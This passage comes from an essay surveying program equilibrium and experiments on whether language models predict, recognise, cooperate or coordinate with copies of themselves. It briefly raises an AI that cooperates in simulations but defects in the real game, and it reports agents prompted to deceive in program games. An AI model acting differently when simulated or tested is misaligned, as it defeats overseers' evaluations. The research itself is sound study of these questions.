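which is much less than the 3 it would have scored by cooperating. A probability of 0.01 would reduce the loss to 0.01 but lengthen the average chain to 100 programs.

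If the probability is too high, a player can gain by defecting. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives an upper limit of two thirds for a game in which defecting against a cooperator scores 4. If it scores 5, the limit falls to one third, because above that a player could gain by defecting occasionally.

### Proof or simulation?

Oesterheld shows that a player doesn't need to know which method the other has chosen. Suppose FairBot meets the simulating program, and let P be "the simulating program cooperates". If P is provable, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does the simulating program, either outright or by copying FairBot's move. So if P is provable, P is true, and by Löb's theorem the system proves P. Both programs therefore cooperate. The simulating program has a 5% chance of cooperating with a constant defector, so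 PrudentBot needs a small change. It has to accept a proof that the other program would defect against a constant defector at least 95% of the time, rather than always.

Simulation usually takes less computation than proof, and it works even when no one can understand the code. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas running one is straightforward. If a program's code is too complicated for a proof, FairBot defects against it, even if the program would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage because it rewards people for writing programs that others can check.

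However, simulation works only if the other program behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real game. In these models it has to, because it receives the same kind of input in both. An AI system that could tell the two apart might cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game. Both methods also assume that the program a player reveals is the one that will run.

Researchers call both methods robust, but Oesterheld says in Filan's interview that nobody has defined the word exactly in this setting. An extra space in a program's code clearly shouldn't matter, but it is less clear how a program should treat another that cooperates 95% of the time.

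### Which outcomes can simulation sustain?

With three players, Oesterheld's original method breaks down. If each program usually runs both of the others, every simulation starts 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 more on average, and they multiply. Let h be the probability that the process ever finishes. Either the program stops at once or both of its simulations have to finish, so

h = 0.05 + 0.95h².

The relevant solution is h = 0.05/0.95, so the programs run forever about 95% of the time.

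Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below 0.05. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise, it runs all the programs on the same sequence with the beginning cut off. Each simulation then has a smaller count than the program that started it, so the process must end. Many simulations are duplicates, so storing their results keeps the running time manageable. Programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than their threat point.

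Without shared random numbers they can sustain less, because a player can defect at random and hope to escape detection. Suppose Ann has $3, which she can keep or send to Bob. Sending it doubles it to $6, and Bob can then keep everything or return $4. If Ann's program runs Bob's once and sends the money only if he returns the $4 in the simulation, Bob does best to be greedy some of the time. If he is greedy with probability ¼, Ann sends the money ¾ of the time and Bob averages

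¾ × (¾ × 2 + ¼ × 6) = $2.25,

which beats the $2 he gets by always being fair. If Ann's program runs his twice with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if he is fair both times, his average falls to about $1.69. No other amount of greed does better than being fair.

Extra simulations don't always help. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others nothing, but if two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. The threat of a lawyer deters a pirate from defecting only if both of the others carry it out together. Suppose one pirate defects with probability ¾, and each of the others independently detects this in ¾ of cases. Both hire the lawyer only 9/16 of the time, so the first pirate averages 10.75 pieces, more than the 10 he would get if everyone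 cooperated.

Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs that use one another's code only by running it cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates, at least if the programs always finish. Tennenholtz's programs can, because when one program's text changes, all the others can detect it at the same time. So although text matching is the most fragile of the three methods, it can sustain outcomes that simulation cannot.

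### Language models that write the programs

People wrote all the programs above. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could read and write programs for such games. Their reading test uses 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public Python library. The model sees a strategy's code and has to predict whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against a program that always cooperates. In a second version, the experimenters removed the comments and replaced the informative class names, and in a third they scrambled all the names in the code. These are some of the accuracies:

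| Model | Original | Class names replaced | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The small effect of scrambling suggests that the better models were following the logic of the code, not just recognising famous strategies by name. They made more mistakes on strategies that involve chance. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what newer ones can do. Because the opponent always cooperates, the test also leaves out one difficulty of a real program game, which is working out what happens when two programs depend on each other.

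For the writing test, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 played each other over ten stages. At each stage, each agent wrote a Python program that received the other program's code, and the two programs played ten rounds. Before writing its next program, each agent could read the other's previous one. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to use deception where it helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran everything ten times, with the prisoner's dilemma and with a game about collecting coins on a grid.

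The deceptive agents did not score much more than their opponents, and all three kinds of agent scored best against the honest ones. One deceptive agent wrote a program that used level-1 planning, which cannot loop. The program simulated a simple opponent's reply to each of its own possible moves in the coin game and picked the move with the best result.

The programs examined their opponents' code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat, which can sustain cooperation over repeated rounds without reading any code. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about program equilibrium. FairBot and the other programs above cooperate in a single round, so a single-round version of the experiment would show whether language models can find such programs on their own.

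Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to calculate how a mixed population would change if the more successful kinds of agent became more common. In the coin game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

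## How well do present AI systems predict themselves and their copies?

The language models in those tournaments could read each other's programs. An AI system that meets a copy of itself usually cannot read the copy's code, so it has to rely on what it knows about itself. It might be able to predict its own behaviour, recognise its own output, choose well against a player it believes is a copy, or coordinate with copies without communicating. A system can have some of these abilities without the others. Success at any of them may come from a self-model, from general knowledge of how such systems behave, or from a reaction to the wording of the prompt.

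### Rooms with and without a button

In *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) tested agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. They built "extended environments", which run a copy of the agent and react to what the copy does. For example, spikes in an ordinary obstacle course might appear when the agent steps on a button, while in an extended one they might appear because the agent would step on a button if there were one.

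In an environment called Tempting Button, the agent goes through a long series of rooms, and a quarter of them contain a button. In a room with a button, the agent scores 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. In a room without one, nothing the agent does matters. The environment asks what the agent would do if the room had a button, and the agent scores −1 if it would push and 1 if it wouldn't. The average scores per room are therefore

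always push: 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5
never push: −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5.

An agent that pushed at random half the time would average 0. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps, five times each:

| Algorithm | Average score per room |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.45 |
| DQN | −0.47 |
| A2C | −0.50 |
| PPO | −0.24 |

All four agents did worse than chance. They correctly learned that pushing a button earns a point. But they couldn't connect their losses in the empty rooms to their habit of pushing buttons, because their actions in those rooms made no difference. To do better, an agent would have to work out what it would do if there were a button, and consider that its score might depend on this.

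Standard learning agents quickly learned to take only the closed box in a repeated version of Newcomb's problem, in which the environment fills that box according to a copy's choice. An agent can learn this from its rewards alone, without a self-model. Its copy faces the same choice, and if the copy acts as the agent does, the agent gets the million whenever it takes only the closed box.

Alexander and colleagues also tried giving agents a "reality check". The modified agent searches its history for any action it would not have taken. If it finds one, it treats the history as a simulation and repeats a single fixed action from then on. It never finds one in an ordinary environment, so it behaves there as before. In some extended environments the change seemed to raise scores, apparently because the agent's hypothetical behaviour becomes simpler, which makes the environment easier to predict.

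### Predicting one's own answers

Researchers can ask a language model what it would do. In the best-known experiment, *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model predicted the first's, which suggests that the first used information that its behaviour alone doesn't reveal. Philosophers call this privileged access. For example, you can know that you are hungry without watching yourself eat.

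The model may have done this by simulation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes, as Binder and colleagues did, that a model could internally work out the answer it would give and then report the property it was asked about, such as whether the answer starts with a vowel. This involves no regress, because the model is simulating its answer to a different prompt from the one it is answering.

Song and colleagues proposed another explanation, based on similarity between models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports their finding that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and that models predict themselves no better than this similarity would suggest. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that this result came from a test of models' judgements about language. It therefore doesn't refute Binder's result, which came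 from a different task and specially trained models. If Song's explanation holds generally, self-prediction relies largely on knowing how models of a certain kind behave. That knowledge would be enough to predict a copy, but a similar model from another company might predict a system almost as well as the system predicts itself.

Some apparent self-knowledge comes from clues that any reader could use. A model can sometimes tell from a sentence it has just written whether its temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is) is high. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out that a model generally reports a high temperature if the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting. A different model that reads the same prompt and sentence guesses just as well.

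The most direct evidence that a model has access to an internal state comes from experiments in which researchers alter that state. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes one in which researchers added the activity pattern for writing in capital letters to a model answering a simple question, then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials the model described what they had added. This is some evidence of a self-model, but it concerns the model's present state, not a choice it has yet to make.

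### Recognising one's own output

There is less evidence on self-recognition, and it conflicts. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) summarises two studies from 2024. Panickssery and colleagues found that models could, without special training, distinguish their own text from text by people and other models. After fine-tuning, the models that recognised their own text better also preferred it more strongly. Davidson and colleagues showed models several answers to a question, including their own, and found that they could not consistently pick out their own. The models seemed to choose whichever answer was best. These results may be compatible, because a model that prefers its own style and picks the text it prefers will appear to recognise its own text.

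Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested the related ability to judge how similar another model is. They gave five models questions from four benchmarks, then showed each model another's answers and reasoning, but not its own answers, and asked it to rate their similarity. All the ratings were between 62% and 99%. They were high even for Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark on which the models' answers agreed much less often. The ratings depended more on which model was judging than on which model it judged, and they fell when the judge saw only the answers without the reasoning. Models seem to take another's plausible argument as a sign that they think alike, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether they would act alike.

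### Playing against a copy

Long and Teplica studied a two-player public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, both players receive 10 points and may put any number of them into a pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and divide equally. A player gets back only 0.8 of each point it contributes, so keeping everything is always better for that player. But if both contribute everything, each ends the round with 16 points instead of 10.

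GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3, with 100 games for each combination of prompts. Half of the prompts described the opponent as "another AI agent", and the other half falsely gave it the model's own name. The experimenters then repeated the study with different wording, no longer naming the opponent in every round or asking for the model's reasoning. One reason was that Sonnet 4 had sometimes reacted to the repetition, complaining in one game about the "SEVENTH reminder". This table shows how much more two of the models contributed per round, on average, when the prompt named them as their own opponent:

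| Model and instruction to both players | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, common good | −2.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o, own payoff | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Sonnet 4, common good | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Sonnet 4, own payoff | +3.3 | +0.5 |

A player that expected its copy to match its choices would have no reason to contribute less when instructed to put the common good first. Rewording the prompt also removed most of the effect, which should not have happened if the effect came from a stable self-model.

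In a third study, four real copies of a model played together, with 50 games per condition. They were copies whether or not the prompt mentioned it, so only the label differed. With the common-good instruction, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when the prompt said it was playing against itself, the opposite of its earlier reaction. Long and Teplica found significant differences in 7 of 12 comparisons. The label affects behaviour, but the effect looks more like a response to wording than a prediction of what a copy will do.

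Instead of using a label, Kundu and colleagues told nine models that the other player's decision-making was X% similar to theirs, then had them play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player scored 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 3 and the cooperator 0. The researchers took ten samples at each level of similarity. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

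When given a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. An evidential reasoner would switch at roughly this point, but the exact threshold depends on what it expects the other player to do when they don't match. The models most often assumed that the other player would then defect. If so, at a similarity score of X, cooperating is worth 2X and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better above 50%. If a mismatch instead means that the other player does the opposite, defecting is worth X + 3(1 − X), and cooperating is better only above 75%.

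The other three behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker, as a causal reasoner would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 90% or 100%. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level.

Some of the models seem to calculate when to cooperate. When the experimenters added 3 points to what a player gains from the other's cooperation, the threshold under the first assumption fell from 50% to 20%, and three of the five models they retested began cooperating at much lower similarities. But the models took much less account of where the similarity score came from. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the prompt said the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, but when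 the score was 100%, one of them still cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two thirds.

This affected the results when the models played each other with similarity scores computed from real answers. With scores based on how often their answers to Humanity's Last Exam agreed, the models averaged 1.02 points, almost what they would have scored by always defecting. With scores based on their own ratings of each other, they averaged 1.62. Their own ratings led to a higher average because they overestimated their similarity, but a player that knew this could exploit them by defecting.

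In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. They found that the models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. This fits the usual arguments for cooperating with a copy, and it means that such cooperation isn't evidence that a model has special knowledge of itself.

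### Attitudes that training can change

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, they found that more capable models were more likely to take only the closed box. Kundu and colleagues cite a similar result from Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. However, the questions don't establish which theory a model follows. According to a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, this is because few of them resemble the smoking lesion problem, and only a few others separate evidential decision theory from updateless theories.

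These puzzles are also famous, so a model may have learned the expected answer along with the puzzle. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* gives an example in which the model Kimi K2.6 had to choose between cooperating and defecting against another instance of itself with the same prompt. It changed its mind several times before deciding to cooperate. One of its reasons was that "many similar LLM prompt engineering puzzles are designed to elicit this cooperation".

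The post describes an experiment in which Kimi learned to defect against its copies. Both players scored 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 2 and the other lost 1. At each training step, the model answered each of 32 prompts 16 times. The experimenter scored each answer against the other 15 answers to the same prompt and reinforced those that scored above their group's average. Defection dominates in this game too, so training moves the model towards it, even though copies that all cooperate do better than copies that all defect. The agents in Tempting Button learned to push in much the same way, because their training rewarded single actions rather than the policy that produced them.

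The training also changed Kimi's answers outside the game. After 70 steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory is correct. In 18 of 20 samples, it said that cooperating with a twin was irrational, compared with none before training. On 130 questions about attitudes from the 2024 set, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. The training was artificial and involved only one model, but it shows that a model's views about playing with its copy can change considerably even when the other player is still a copy.

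### Coordinating without communication

Copies can coordinate without any theory of each other if they tend to give the same answer anyway. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, separated this tendency from deliberate coordination. They asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. Some prompts asked only for a valid answer, some rewarded giving the same answer as another player, and some rewarded giving a different one. The models answered each of 12 questions 50 times under each condition, for a total of 28,800 answers. The table shows how often two independent answers agreed:

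| Goal | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Same answer | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Different answers | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models' high agreement when matching is rewarded comes mostly, but not entirely, from shared habits. They chose 1 about 6% of the time when asked for any positive number, but 79% of the time when they had to match another player. They apparently chose an answer that would stand out to the other player too.

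They did much worse when they had to differ, as the robots at the doorway must. Unlike the robots, two copies of a language model usually make independent random choices as they write, so they could break the symmetry. Yet one model, Gemma 3 27B, gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time. In their written reasoning on these tasks, the models mostly discussed choosing something obscure, which may explain the result. This works against a player who gives the obvious answer, but a copy is likely to think of the same obscure answer. Level-k planners make a similar mistake when they expect their copies to think one step less than they do.

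Lack of ability doesn't fully explain the result. When the experimenters asked the models to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies gave the same answer only 12% of the time. Raising the temperature also helped copies give different answers, but made it harder for them to give the same one.

Telling the models that the other player was an exact copy hardly helped. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when matching was rewarded, and fell by 2 points when differing was rewarded. The models wrote more about randomising and about having a copy as a partner, but mostly failed to act on this reasoning. Ballestero and colleagues collected their main data in November 2025, so newer models may do better.

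### Failures that researchers have yet to test

Two failures known from theory have therefore appeared in working systems. Copies choose alike when they need to differ, and learning agents settle on actions that are good individually but bad as a policy. The models also give inflated similarity ratings, a third problem that theory mostly avoids by assuming a planner already knows how similar its copy is.

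None of these experiments could have produced an endless regress, because none let a model run its copy before choosing. A language model can also write only a limited amount, so a regress in its reasoning would probably look like repeated changes of mind until it ran out of space. Kimi's wavering is a mild example, but it ended. A better test would be to let two coding agents start copies of each other and check whether they limit how many levels deep the copies go.

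The experiments also don't test counterpredictive agents, which, like Askell's Bob, have a reason to defy their own predictions. Binder's models predicted their behaviour in hypothetical situations, and the predictions had no effect on what they did. An experimenter could test whether self-prediction fails in the counterpredictive case by asking a model to predict its next answer, showing it the prediction, and rewarding it for giving a different answer.

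The failures that depend on proof are further from what these studies measured. The models didn't choose by searching for proofs about their own actions, so they couldn't have found a spurious proof that the $10 bill was worthless. None of them had to prove that a successor was safe before handing over to it.
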